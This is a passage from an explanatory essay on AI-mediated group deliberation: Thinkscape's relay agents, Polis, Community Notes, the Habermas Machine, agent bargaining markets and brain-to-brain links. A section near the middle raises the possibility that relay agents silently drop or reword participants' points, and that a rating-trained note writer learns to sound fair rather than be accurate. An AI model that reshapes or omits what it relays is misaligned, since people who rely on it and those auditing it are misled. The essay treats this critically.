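Rosenberg and colleagues excluded six forecasts as toss-ups because their scores were between −0.08 and 0.08. The groups got 31 of the remaining 50 right, or 62%. The p-value was 0.059, meaning that coin tosses would do at least this well about 6% of the time. This p-value comes from a one-sided test, which considers only whether the groups did better than chance. A two-sided test, which also considers whether they did worse, would give about 0.12.

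With 50 games, the groups' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 74%, which ranges from no better than a coin toss to far better than professional gamblers. Rosenberg and colleagues note that professionals rarely sustain more than about 55%. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time in the long run would get 31 or more out of 50 about one time in five. A study would need roughly 600 games to have a good chance of distinguishing such a forecaster from a coin toss.

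The study also omits the simplest baseline, a majority vote. Every participant made a private prediction before each discussion, but the paper does not report how often the majority was right. It compares the groups only with individuals. The 43 people who predicted at least 12 games were right 52% of the time on average, and the groups did better than 36 of them. If 27 people are each right 52% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 58% of the time. The fans' errors were probably correlated, so a vote would have been less accurate than that. But even a modest gain from voting would account for most of the groups' advantage over individuals.

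The paper's more impressive figure, 68% accuracy, excludes the 12 forecasts with the least conversation, measured in characters typed per person per minute. The groups got only five of those right. They got 26 of the other 38 games right, and the p-value fell to 0.017. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that livelier discussion produces better forecasts. But if conversation were unrelated to accuracy, a gap at least this large between the 12 quiet games and the rest would still appear about one time in six.

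They do not say that they chose this cutoff before seeing the results, and an earlier study by the same four researchers suggests that they had no fixed rule. In *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task* (2025), Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues had groups predict 59 baseball games. They also divided those games by how much people talked, but counted messages instead of characters and split the games at the average instead of removing the lowest quarter.

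The baseball study's headline result also came from a subset of games. Groups were right in 78% of the 27 games for which the software rated their forecast as high-confidence, but in only 41% of the other 32. Over all 59 games they were right 58% of the time, while the bookmakers' odds implied about 55%. When people talked more than average, the groups got 18 of 29 games right, compared with 16 of 30 when they talked less. This difference is in the same direction as the basketball result, but it is small. Among the low-confidence forecasts, groups did worse when they talked more (31% right, against 47%). Researchers who can choose among several ways of dividing their games are more likely to find one that looks significant, even if they choose in good faith.

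The company's publicity is less careful than its papers. Unanimous AI (2026) announced that the groups were 62% accurate "across 56 NBA games", but that figure covers only the 50 games that the researchers scored. *We've Been Busy* claims that the company's teams beat Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, by 62% to 55%, "a statistically significant margin". In the paper, the test of accuracy against Polymarket was not significant (p = 0.062), and it used the groups' 68% accuracy in the 38 livelier games. A second test was significant, but it compared the groups' profits with those of people who bet at random. The paper also gives Polymarket's accuracy in the 50 scored games as 54.8%, which is impossible, since 27 correct picks would be 54% and 28 would be 56%.

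### A better experiment, on a different agent

Unanimous AI has since shown that it can run the kind of experiment needed to test the relay. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that looks up facts on the internet and offers them to the group without being asked. Rooms of four or five people predicted 34 baseball games. For each game, the researchers randomly gave half the rooms an agent, then swapped the conditions for the next game. People talked in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the agent's effect.

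Rooms with the agent picked the winner in 42 of 55 decided forecasts (76%), compared with 33 of 55 (60%) for rooms without it. The agent made no significant difference when rooms predicted the total number of runs. In a model that combined both kinds of question, its effect on picking winners narrowly missed significance (p = 0.073). The result is promising for this agent, but the agent brings in new information, whereas the surrogates are only supposed to pass on what people in other rooms have said. The company could test whether the relay works by running the same experiment with the relay switched on in half of its sessions.

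Ideally, someone outside the company would run it. Unanimous AI staff co-wrote every test of the relay described here, and there seems to be no independent replication. Several of the papers have co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University, who presumably have less to gain from a good result, but those studies are still not independent. Rosenberg is both the company's chief executive and its chief scientist, and the company has a contract to build the relay into Microsoft Teams for the US Air Force. These interests don't make the results false, but they make it more important that the published comparisons leave out the one that could show the relay adds nothing.

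### Why participants like it

People prefer Thinkscape to a crowded chat room. In *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI* (2025), Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues asked two groups of 75 people to think of new products that a company could make from unsold traffic cones or toilet plungers. Each group spent 12 minutes on each object, discussing one in a single chat room and the other in Thinkscape's linked rooms of five. One group started with the chat room and the other with the linked rooms, so the order could not explain the preference.

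In 147 surveys, 75% of participants preferred the linked rooms overall. According to John Miller's *Using Principles of Swarm Intelligence, Study Compared Platforms That Allow Brainstorming*, a summary published by Carnegie Mellon, more than 80% felt more heard, and similar numbers felt more ownership of the answers and more commitment to them. These benefits are useful to an organisation that wants people to carry out what they have agreed. A majority also thought the linked rooms produced better answers, but the researchers did not count the ideas or have anyone rate them.

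The single chat room was also a weak baseline, because a message in a room of 75 scrolls away in seconds, while in a room of five the other four people can easily read and answer it. Participants might have been just as happy in small rooms without a relay. Those who felt heard in a room of five may not have reached the other 70 people, since that depended on what the agents passed on.

### What the agents could leave out or change

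In a session of 250 people divided into rooms of five, each person hears four others directly and the other 245 only through the agent. Rosenberg writes that the agents bring in no outside information but "modulate the wording and emphasis" of what they pass on, to convey how strongly the original speakers felt. An agent that makes an objection sound firmer or more tentative than it was could change how another room responds without inventing anything.

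The matching engine can also mislead people even when it passes on every point accurately. Suppose a company asks its staff about moving to a new office, and 13 of 14 rooms are in favour. The engine selects arguments that challenge each room, so it sends the one opposed room's objections to the other 13. Staff in those rooms all hear an agent argue against the move, and may conclude that the company is evenly divided. Thinkscape also shows participants a chart of support across the whole group, which would correct this impression, but the chart depends on how the software interprets what people wrote.

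The example is plausible. Unanimous AI's *"Thinkscape All-Hands" Allows HR Leaders to Do the Impossible* (2026) announced a version of Thinkscape for holding conversations with an entire workforce. In that setting, the employer buys a system that employees have to rely on.

Participants know that the agent in their room is an AI because a short video explains the system before they start, but they can't see the conversation it is reporting. If someone makes a good point and nothing comes back, they can't tell whether the other rooms rejected it or never received it. Checking is even harder when participants speak different languages. In a demonstration described by Unanimous AI (2026), 114 people speaking seven languages joined one discussion, so many of them could not have read the original remarks even if they had seen them.

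According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the system stores every assertion that participants make and can produce a detailed account of how the group reached its decision. An outside reviewer could use these records to compare a sample of relayed messages with the originals and look for points that the agents never passed on. None of the studies reports such a comparison. Participants probably would not notice when an agent drops or rewords a point, because they don't have access to the other rooms, but none of the studies tests this either.

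## Can AI help large populations find agreement and strike bargains?

The tests of relayed conversation used puzzles and games, which have right answers. A town deciding whether to close a street to through traffic faces a different problem, because its residents want different things. Software could look for proposals that opposing camps both accept, draft a compromise, or give every resident an AI agent to bargain for them.

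Each approach produces results that are easy to count, such as approved statements or completed deals, but it is much harder to tell whether people make a better decision. For example, a town can agree unanimously on a traffic scheme that makes congestion worse.

### How Polis groups people by their votes

Polis is an open-source website for large consultations. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's by clicking "agree", "disagree" or "pass", but they can't reply to one another.

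The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, recording agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It then uses a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the two main directions along which people's votes differ, and places everyone on a map along those directions. People who vote alike end up close together, and a clustering program divides them into groups. The groups come entirely from the votes, so participants don't have to name a party or pick a side.

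Polis can then look for statements that do well in every group. This is an example of bridging, which ranks statements by whether people who usually disagree approve of them. One of Polis's measures multiplies the groups' approval rates. Suppose the votes divide 100 people into 80 who mostly drive through the street and 20 who mostly live on it. "Keep the street open" is approved by 90% of the drivers and 20% of the residents, or 76% of everyone. "Close it at school times" is approved by 60% of each group. A simple vote favours keeping the street open, but the bridging measure favours closing it at school times, which scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while keeping it open scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

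A statement can also do well in every group because it is vague. Almost everyone agrees that the street should be safe for children, but that doesn't settle what to do about it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that votes on separate statements can miss the reasoning behind people's views. Polis can show officials where agreement is possible, but someone still has to turn that into a decision.

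### How Community Notes scores a note

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, uses bridging to decide which corrections to show. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software models each rating like this:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

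The overall mean, μ, reflects how favourable ratings are in general. The rater term, i_u, is how generous rater u tends to be, and the note term, i_n, is how helpful note n seems to raters of all kinds. The last two terms are hidden viewpoint scores for the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating when the scores have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

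Community Notes' method comes from systems that predict which films a person will like, according to *Gaming Consensus* (2026). Film services use viewpoint scores to match films to each customer's taste, while Community Notes uses them to remove the effect of taste. It shows a note publicly only if i_n, the part of the note's appeal that viewpoint can't explain, is at least 0.40.

The software estimates all the terms together by finding the values that best fit past ratings, without being given anyone's political views. In practice, raters with negative scores tend to rate like left-leaning people, and those with positive scores like right-leaning people, as Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

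Suppose μ is 0.30, all raters are equally generous (so i_u is 0), and they belong to two camps with viewpoint scores of +1 and −1. Two notes each receive 90 ratings from Camp A and 10 from Camp B.

| | Note liked by one camp | Note liked moderately by both |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from Camp A | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Average rating from Camp B | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.91 | 0.75 |
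| Note's viewpoint score, f_n | 0.45 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness, i_n | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

For the first note, the model has to satisfy two equations, one for each camp:

0.30 + i_n + f_n = 1.00

0.30 + i_n − f_n = 0.10

Adding them gives i_n = 0.25, and subtracting them gives f_n = 0.45. The note has the higher average rating only because most of its raters came from the camp that liked it.

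If Camp B never rates the first note, the second equation disappears, and any values of i_n and f_n that add up to 0.70 fit the ratings equally well. The software chooses between them by penalising large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the weights of the penalties as 0.15 for the note term and 0.03 for the viewpoint scores. The cheapest solution makes f_n five times as large as i_n, which leaves i_n at about 0.12. A note therefore can't reach 0.40 on one camp's enthusiasm alone, even if every rater in that camp calls it helpful. (In the two-camp example, the penalties barely change the results.)

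X gives each rater a single viewpoint score "to avoid overfitting", according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), and expects to add more dimensions as its data grow. With one score, the software can't fully represent people who agree about economics but disagree about religion, so it may mistake agreement within a camp for agreement between camps.

### Does approval from both camps make a note accurate?

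The formula does not measure truth. X assumes that notes both camps find helpful will usually be accurate, and some evidence supports this. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were judged entirely accurate. It also cites a finding that reposts of a misleading post fall by 46% after a note appears. Miller and colleagues run Community Notes for X, but other researchers produced these results.

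Approval is a less reliable guide when one camp rejects an accurate correction, because the note then stays hidden. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme in several languages, points out that bridging also does nothing about bias by omission. Raters may also have a reason to follow the expected verdict. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), people who mark a note as helpful may receive negative feedback if the algorithm later classifies it as not helpful. If they guess what others will say, their ratings become less independent.

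Before AI writers arrived, the programme's main weakness was coverage. Volunteers proposed roughly 100,000 notes in January 2024, and X's algorithm classified only 7,688 as helpful, according to *HelloFresh* (2024), which uses the notes to test language models. Many of the others had too few ratings, since a note needs about ten to have a realistic chance of appearing. Notes that appear late also can't undo earlier reposts.

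In September 2025, X began letting outside developers run AI programs that propose notes, though people still do all the rating. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of notes rated helpful was 86% higher a year later. Their own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the helpful notes in June 2026 and used only 22% of all ratings. When it and another writer both covered a post, it proposed a note first 60% of the time. Its notes are still far from immediate, since the typical post was about three hours old when it reached even the fastest list available to AI writers.

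The 86% figure compares two dates, so other changes at X could have contributed to the growth. Miller and colleagues argue that AI notes add to human ones, since 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human proposal. They think volunteers saw the AI note and were satisfied. But some of those volunteers might have written a note if the AI hadn't written one first, and others may never have seen the post.

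Their evaluation covers approval, speed and views, but has no separate check of accuracy. This matters because the Community Writer learns from past ratings what people find helpful, and it deletes its own notes, sometimes after just three ratings, if they seem unlikely to succeed. A program trained this way may learn to write notes that are accurate or notes that just sound fair. Because one program writes half of the notes that X shows, a systematic mistake that raters miss would appear on many posts.

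In a more independent test, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But the AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, and the penalties in the formula pull such notes' scores towards zero.

When Li and Bakker analysed individual ratings instead, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher on the 0-to-1 scale among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes again did slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.18, but were not significantly more likely to reach the threshold for being shown. AI notes therefore seem at least as acceptable as human ones, though most of their advantage comes from left-leaning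 and neutral raters. These ratings can't establish which notes were more accurate.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a compromise

Community Notes and Polis can only choose among statements that someone has proposed, but a language model can write a new one. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to do this called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

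About five people each privately write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts many group statements, and a second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election, using a voting rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Using rankings also prevents people from gaining influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

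The members rank the resulting statements and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements and runs another election, and the members then rank the results. They preferred the revised winner to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. In a separate experiment, statements that used the criticisms beat statements that ignored them, so people weren't just favouring whatever came last.

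To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as a mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. Group members chose the AI's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but not significantly better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The AI did modestly better than these amateur mediators. Its bigger advantage was speed, as it wrote its statements in seconds while the mediators took several minutes.

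Groups were also less divided afterwards. Agreement, measured as the percentage on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side, rose by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority turns a 3–2 split into a 4–1 split and raises agreement from 20 to 60 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups.

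Agreement did not rise in groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. But those people couldn't reply to each other, so the comparison shows that mediation did more than reading and rating opinions, but not whether it does more than conversation. An exploratory analysis found that views converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator, whether human or AI.

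A system that seeks agreement could side with the majority. To check this, the researchers used software to estimate how much each side's opinions contributed to the statements. Minorities made up 29% of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and about 36% in the revised ones, presumably because they had criticised the first version. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

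The most realistic test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. These figures don't show whether the participants' judgement improved. Citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts, but this one did not. The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts, so if everyone in a group believes something false, it can write a false statement that they all endorse.

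### Can participants trace and challenge the compromise?

Critics mostly object to treating agreement as the goal. Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of them. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted discussions to be steered towards consensus, and that people lose some autonomy when software aims for it. Oleart and Palomo Hernández worry that such systems replace political action with optimised text. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate. Participants in the Habermas Machine never talk to each other, so they have little chance to build the trust they might need to carry out an agreement.

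The designers share some of these concerns. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that in a large group, a system rewarded for approval might produce short, bland statements. It would also be hard for anyone to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included invented ones. They suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. People could inspect the statements at every stage.

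Dividing people up this way creates a risk for thinly spread minorities. If one person in ten holds a view, a typical table has one person who holds it. If the tables' statements leave that view out, it never reaches the later stages, even though 100 people hold it.

Zaghouani proposes ways to catch such omissions. Besides likely approval, the system would score how well a draft covers each cluster of opinion and how many important criticisms it leaves out. It would also link each clause to the contributions behind it. To test a link, the system would remove a contribution, generate the draft again, and check whether the clause changed. This should work well for a point that only one person made, but if 50 people made the same point, removing one person's contribution would probably change nothing.

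Under Zaghouani's proposal, participants could challenge clauses that misrepresent them, members of underrepresented groups would get extra challenges, and humans would have to approve the final text. This would make it easier to tell whether people had endorsed a fair account of their views. But nobody has tested the design yet, and a compromise could be perfectly traceable and still be bad policy.

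### Could personal agents bargain for everyone?

People taking part in AI-mediated deliberation still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that agents acting on their owners' preferences could also make deals to settle many of the conflicts that governments now settle with rules.

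The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase. If a factory's smoke bothers one neighbour, the two can agree on a payment that leaves both better off than either a ban or unlimited smoke would. With 10,000 neighbours, this rarely happens, because someone has to find everyone affected, negotiate with them all, and make sure everyone keeps to the deal. Economists call these burdens transaction costs.

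Krier expects AI agents to cut all of these costs. For example, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma could set a high price for diesel lorries to use the street. A delivery lorry's agent would compare that price with the cost of a detour, then either pay the residents or reroute the lorry. Software would hold the money until both sides had done their part, so nobody would need to go to court over a small sum. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has built a programme around a similar hope. In its programme thesis, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is "collapsing" these costs. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a paper by economists, makes a more conditional case, in which the results depend on how capable the agents are and whether they can operate across platforms.

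People still have an incentive to bluff when negotiation becomes easier. Krier discusses a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood, any of whom could demand an absurd sum. He suggests that the owners form a bargaining club. Each would privately enter the least they would accept, and software would combine the figures into one offer. He argues that owners would do best to answer honestly, because exaggerating risks losing the deal and does not increase their share.

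That depends on how the club divides the money. Suppose ten owners would each accept £10,000, the developer would pay up to £200,000, and the club adds up the claims and shares the payment equally. If everyone is honest, each owner gets £10,000. If one claims £60,000, the total rises to £150,000, the developer still accepts, and everyone gets an extra £5,000. If five owners claim £60,000, the total is £350,000 and the deal collapses, even though it would have benefited everyone. Krier also suggests a regular tax on the price each owner claims, which would discourage exaggeration, but someone would have to set the rate and collect it.

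Prices also give more weight to people with more money. A rich driver who is mildly impatient can outbid a poor family that badly needs clean air. Krier proposes that agents use equal votes for matters such as a neighbourhood's character, and prices for commercial ones such as delivery routes. Residents would then need to agree on which matters are for sale, which agents can't settle by bidding.

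### What happens when agents trade

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested whether AI agents can find good deals. In this simulated market from Microsoft, agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that served a particular dish and had live music. It could search, ask questions, consider offers and pay. An order had value only if it met all the customer's requirements, and the customer's benefit was that value minus the price.

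When the software gave agents the three best-matching businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible total benefit. When agents had to search on their own, the leading commercial models did better than a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the other requirements, but they did not beat a random choice among the restaurants that met every requirement.

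When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on a setting that limited its reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering a better deal. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may search better, but Krier's plan depends on agents comparing offers from very large numbers of people, and these agents did worse with more options.

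The number of deals AI agents reach can also overstate how well they bargain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargained over supply contracts while each side kept some information private. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains before delay was counted. But they took about three rounds on average, while perfectly rational negotiators would have needed 1.25. With losses from delay included, the agents kept only 66.2% of the possible gains, compared with 96.4% for the rational negotiators.

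*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which five agents on one side of a market had to pair up with five on the other. The results were closer to what the designers intended when the rules made honesty each agent's best strategy. This supports Krier's view that agents need institutions around them, though ten agents with fixed preferences are much simpler than the population of a city.

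In *Project Deal*, Anthropic had agents running on its Claude models buy and sell employees' belongings, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Many participants liked it, and some said they would pay for a similar service. This is good evidence that agents can save people the trouble of haggling. But the average deal was worth about $22, and the traders were colleagues who had little reason to cheat each other.

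Anthropic also tested whether a better model gets its user better deals. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, the company ran four versions of the market without telling the participants. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its most advanced model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic reports that people with Opus got objectively better outcomes. Opus agents completed about two more deals each on average, according to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. This is a large difference, since the 69 participants averaged about five deals each, counting each deal for both buyer and seller.

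Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, the gap is unlikely to reflect differences between the people. It fits earlier simulations. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found large differences in the deals that various models obtained for their users, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. Some of a stronger agent's advantage may come from finding trades that benefit both sides, and some from getting a better price at the other person's expense. If stronger agents cost more, those better prices would move money towards people who can already afford them. VPNCentral warns that the losing side may still feel that the deal was fair.

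## Could brains be linked directly, and should anyone want to join?

People who vote on Polis, chat on Thinkscape or instruct an AI agent first have to put their thoughts into words or clicks. A direct link between brains would skip that step. Diamandis had such links in mind when he predicted a "meta-intelligence". Researchers have already built a very limited version that sent yes-or-no answers from two people's brains to a third person's, though far more slowly than the three could have spoken.

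Much faster links between brains might let people share experiences and intentions as well as messages, and some philosophers think this would be desirable. But the more closely people were linked, the harder it would be for them to leave or to tell which wishes were their own.

### How BrainNet joined three people

In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018) linked people at the University of Washington in groups of three to play a simplified version of Tetris. In each of 16 trials, the group had to decide whether to turn a falling block upside down to fill a gap at the bottom of the screen. Two players, the Senders, could see the whole screen. The third, the Receiver, controlled the block but couldn't see the gap. The players sat in separate rooms and could communicate only through the link.

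A Sender who wanted to turn the block looked at a light flashing 17 times a second, and one who didn't looked at another flashing 15 times a second. The brain's visual area responds at the same rate as the light a person is attending to, and electroencephalography (EEG) can detect this rhythm through electrodes on the scalp. Software compared the two rhythms for 10 seconds and sent the Sender's answer over the internet to the Receiver's computer.

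A magnetic coil at the back of the Receiver's head then delivered one Sender's answer as a pulse lasting a thousandth of a second. For "yes", the pulse was strong enough to make the Receiver see a flash of light that wasn't there. For "no", it was weaker and the Receiver saw nothing. The other Sender's answer followed eight seconds later, a delay that safety guidelines required. The Receiver then chose by looking at one of two flashing lights, and the Senders saw the result and had one chance to correct it.

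The five groups chose correctly in 81.25% of trials on average, or 13 out of 16, compared with the eight expected from guessing. By design, the software made one Sender's messages wrong in ten of the trials. A Receiver who trusted both Senders equally would have had to guess in those ten, and so would have got about 11 of the 16 right even if everything else had worked perfectly. Receivers learned the result after each trial and gradually came to rely on the better Sender.

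Chance is a low baseline, however, because the Senders could see the answer. The better Senders' decisions were significantly more accurate than their groups' decisions, so a group would have done better if its better Sender had played alone. BrainNet showed that information can pass between brains, but it did not show that a linked group can outperform its best member.

The Senders passed very little information to the Receiver. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, and reading it took 10 seconds, so each Sender could transmit at most 0.1 bits a second. Even the better Sender's answer accounted for only about a third of a bit of the Receiver's decision.

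### Why writing to a brain is the harder half

A link between two brains has to read from one and write to the other, and it can't be faster than the slower of the two steps. Reading is much more advanced than writing. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) cites two systems from 2023 that translated neural signals into sentences at 62 and 78 words a minute, around half the speed of ordinary conversation.

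| Link | Path | Speed | Rough information rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Mouth to ear | About 150 words a minute | 12.5 bits a second |
| Speech implants, 2023 | Brain to computer | 62 and 78 words a minute | 5 to 6.5 bits a second |
| BrainNet | Brain to brain | One yes-or-no answer in 10 seconds | 0.1 bits a second at most |

The last column makes the crude assumption that a word carries five bits, enough to pick one of 32 equally likely words. BrainNet would still come last under any reasonable alternative.

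If a speech implant sent someone's words to another person at 78 words a minute, the recipient would still have to read or hear them, so the link would not run directly from brain to brain. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a patient called Sarah and her partner, who both wear bands of electrodes. When software recognises that Sarah is thinking "yes", "no" or "I love you", her partner hears the message through an earpiece in a copy of her voice. Zohny and Savulescu think existing technology could in principle do this, but it would only read from Sarah's brain, and her partner would still receive the message as sound. Writing a ten-word sentence into her partner's brain with BrainNet's pulses would take more than six minutes, at five bits a word and eight seconds between pulses.

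Progress in reading brain activity also comes partly from AI that guesses what a person probably means. Zohny and Savulescu describe a decoder that combines brain scans with a language model to reconstruct a story someone is hearing or imagining. It needs no surgery, but some of the wording comes from the model. If such a decoder relayed messages between people, the recipient might get a thought the sender never had.

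Researchers have gone further with animals, using electrodes implanted in the brain. In one experiment that Jiang and colleagues describe, the electrodes read from and wrote to the brains of several rats. The linked brains solved simple computing problems, including a weather forecast based on data from a local airport. The rats knew nothing about the weather or each other, so the experiment used their brains as components of a computer and did not help them share thoughts. In another experiment, three monkeys moved a virtual arm together, but the computer combined their signals without writing anything back to their brains.

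### Will brains connect to the cloud by the mid-2030s?

Diamandis predicted in 2016 that people would connect their brains to the cloud by the mid-2030s. A weak form of this is already close, because the implants of 2023 would need few changes to send a patient's brain signals to an online server for decoding.

A meta-intelligence would need thoughts to travel in both directions, and large numbers of healthy people would have to accept surgery unless non-surgical methods became far better. The first human demonstration, in 2013, linked two people and BrainNet linked three, but each message was still a single bit. Jiang and colleagues suggest, as a direction for research, stimulating areas of the brain that deal with more complex information, such as concepts.

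They also suggest that a cloud server could route signals between brains all over the world. That part would be easy, since BrainNet already sent its messages by an ordinary internet protocol. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) argues that the next generation of mobile networks could make an "Internet of Brains" practical. Its example of a brain network is still a BrainNet-type system, in which a Receiver who can't see the screen relies on others. A faster network would hardly help such a system, because an old dial-up modem could carry data more than half a million times as fast as a BrainNet Sender. Unless someone finds a much better way to send information into the brain, the strong version of Diamandis's forecast is unlikely to come true on time.

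Faster communication would not be enough to make a group wiser. Zohny and Savulescu argue that the senses are a narrow bottleneck and that bypassing them could let far more information through. But people can already get far more text than they have time to understand. To make a group wiser, a direct link would have to deliver understanding, but BrainNet delivered a flash that the Receiver still had to interpret.

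### The case for a hivemind society

John Danaher and Steve Petersen argue in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2020) that such a union could be a good way to live. In their broad sense, a hivemind is a group whose members together form an additional agent that matters morally, as a couple or a company arguably does. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the group and no one can recover them as separate agents, so only the group has moral value. The difference is one of degree, and either kind could have as few as two members. They mainly defend the narrow kind.

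They measure the closeness of a union on two scales. Rational unity is how far members share beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation. Experiential unity, which they call phenomenological unity, is how far members see, hear or feel the same thing. A well-run company has a fair amount of rational unity and almost no experiential unity.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins whose brains are connected at the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. According to Zohny and Savulescu, each can report what the other's eyes see, and when Tatiana eats certain foods, Krista reacts with dislike. The twins seem to share a taste but disagree about whether it is pleasant.

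Danaher and Petersen begin with an argument for keeping an open mind:

1. If moral norms change dramatically over time and between cultures, people should be open to the possibility that their own norms are wrong, and to experimenting with others.
2. Moral norms do change in this way.
3. People should therefore be open to the possibility that their own norms are wrong, and willing to consider or experiment with others.

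They add that Western individualism, which holds that the individual matters most morally, is one of these norms, so people should be open to alternatives such as the hivemind.

The second premise is hard to deny, since a European man in the late 1700s would probably have endorsed slavery and legal torture. The first is weaker, because a change in norms may correct a mistake and so leave less reason to doubt the new norm. In most of the argument's examples, such as the end of slavery and the extension of legal rights to women, individuals gained protection from the people around them, so this history could equally be a reason to trust individualism. The conclusion also groups considering a hivemind with trying one, although only trying one could be irreversible.

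The philosopher Tim Christie doubts that people can even assess a hivemind society, because its morality would differ too much from theirs. Danaher and Petersen reply that individualism is fairly recent and local, and that people could approach a hivemind gradually. For example, a button on the skull might at first let someone silently tell their husband that they want to leave a party. Later, a grandmother might watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes. People could justify each step by values they already hold, but the step could also change the values by which they judge the next one, so a series of acceptable steps might lead somewhere they had good reason to avoid.

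### Would a hivemind be better for its members?

Danaher and Petersen claim that the benefits of a hivemind could make up for significant losses, though not that it would be best for everyone. They expect a hivemind to help with intimacy, problem-solving, impartiality and meaning.

Even the closest couples can't feel each other's feelings, so a brain link that let them share experiences might bring them closer than any couple has been. One objection is that intimacy requires two people. Danaher and Petersen answer that a partial union would keep some separateness, and that people who seek intimacy are trying to remove boundaries anyway. The first answer is reasonable, but the second doesn't work for the narrow hivemind, because if removing the boundaries leaves only one mind, that mind has nobody to be close to.

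People already depend on groups to solve problems. Some modern scientific papers, for example, contain so much specialised work that no single author understands all of it. Danaher and Petersen conclude from this that society will need more rational unity to keep solving its problems. Shared goals may well help a team coordinate, but if a thousand members hold exactly the same beliefs, pooling their judgements is no better than asking one of them.

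The case for impartiality draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that personal identity is only a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and other mental states. Parfit found that believing this made him less self-absorbed. Danaher and Petersen suggest that members of a hivemind would likewise stop favouring themselves over each other. That may be true, but the hivemind could still be selfish towards everyone outside it. In *Merging Minds*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) also doubt that a collective mind would be more impartial.

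Danaher and Petersen point out that, under the main secular theories, a life is meaningful if it contains satisfaction, achieves something valuable, or both. A collective could make either possible. Joining one might also let people become part of something that outlives them, much as companies outlive their founders. But the members would still die, so this is more a reason to value the collective's survival than a way for them to escape death.

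### Three objections and their replies

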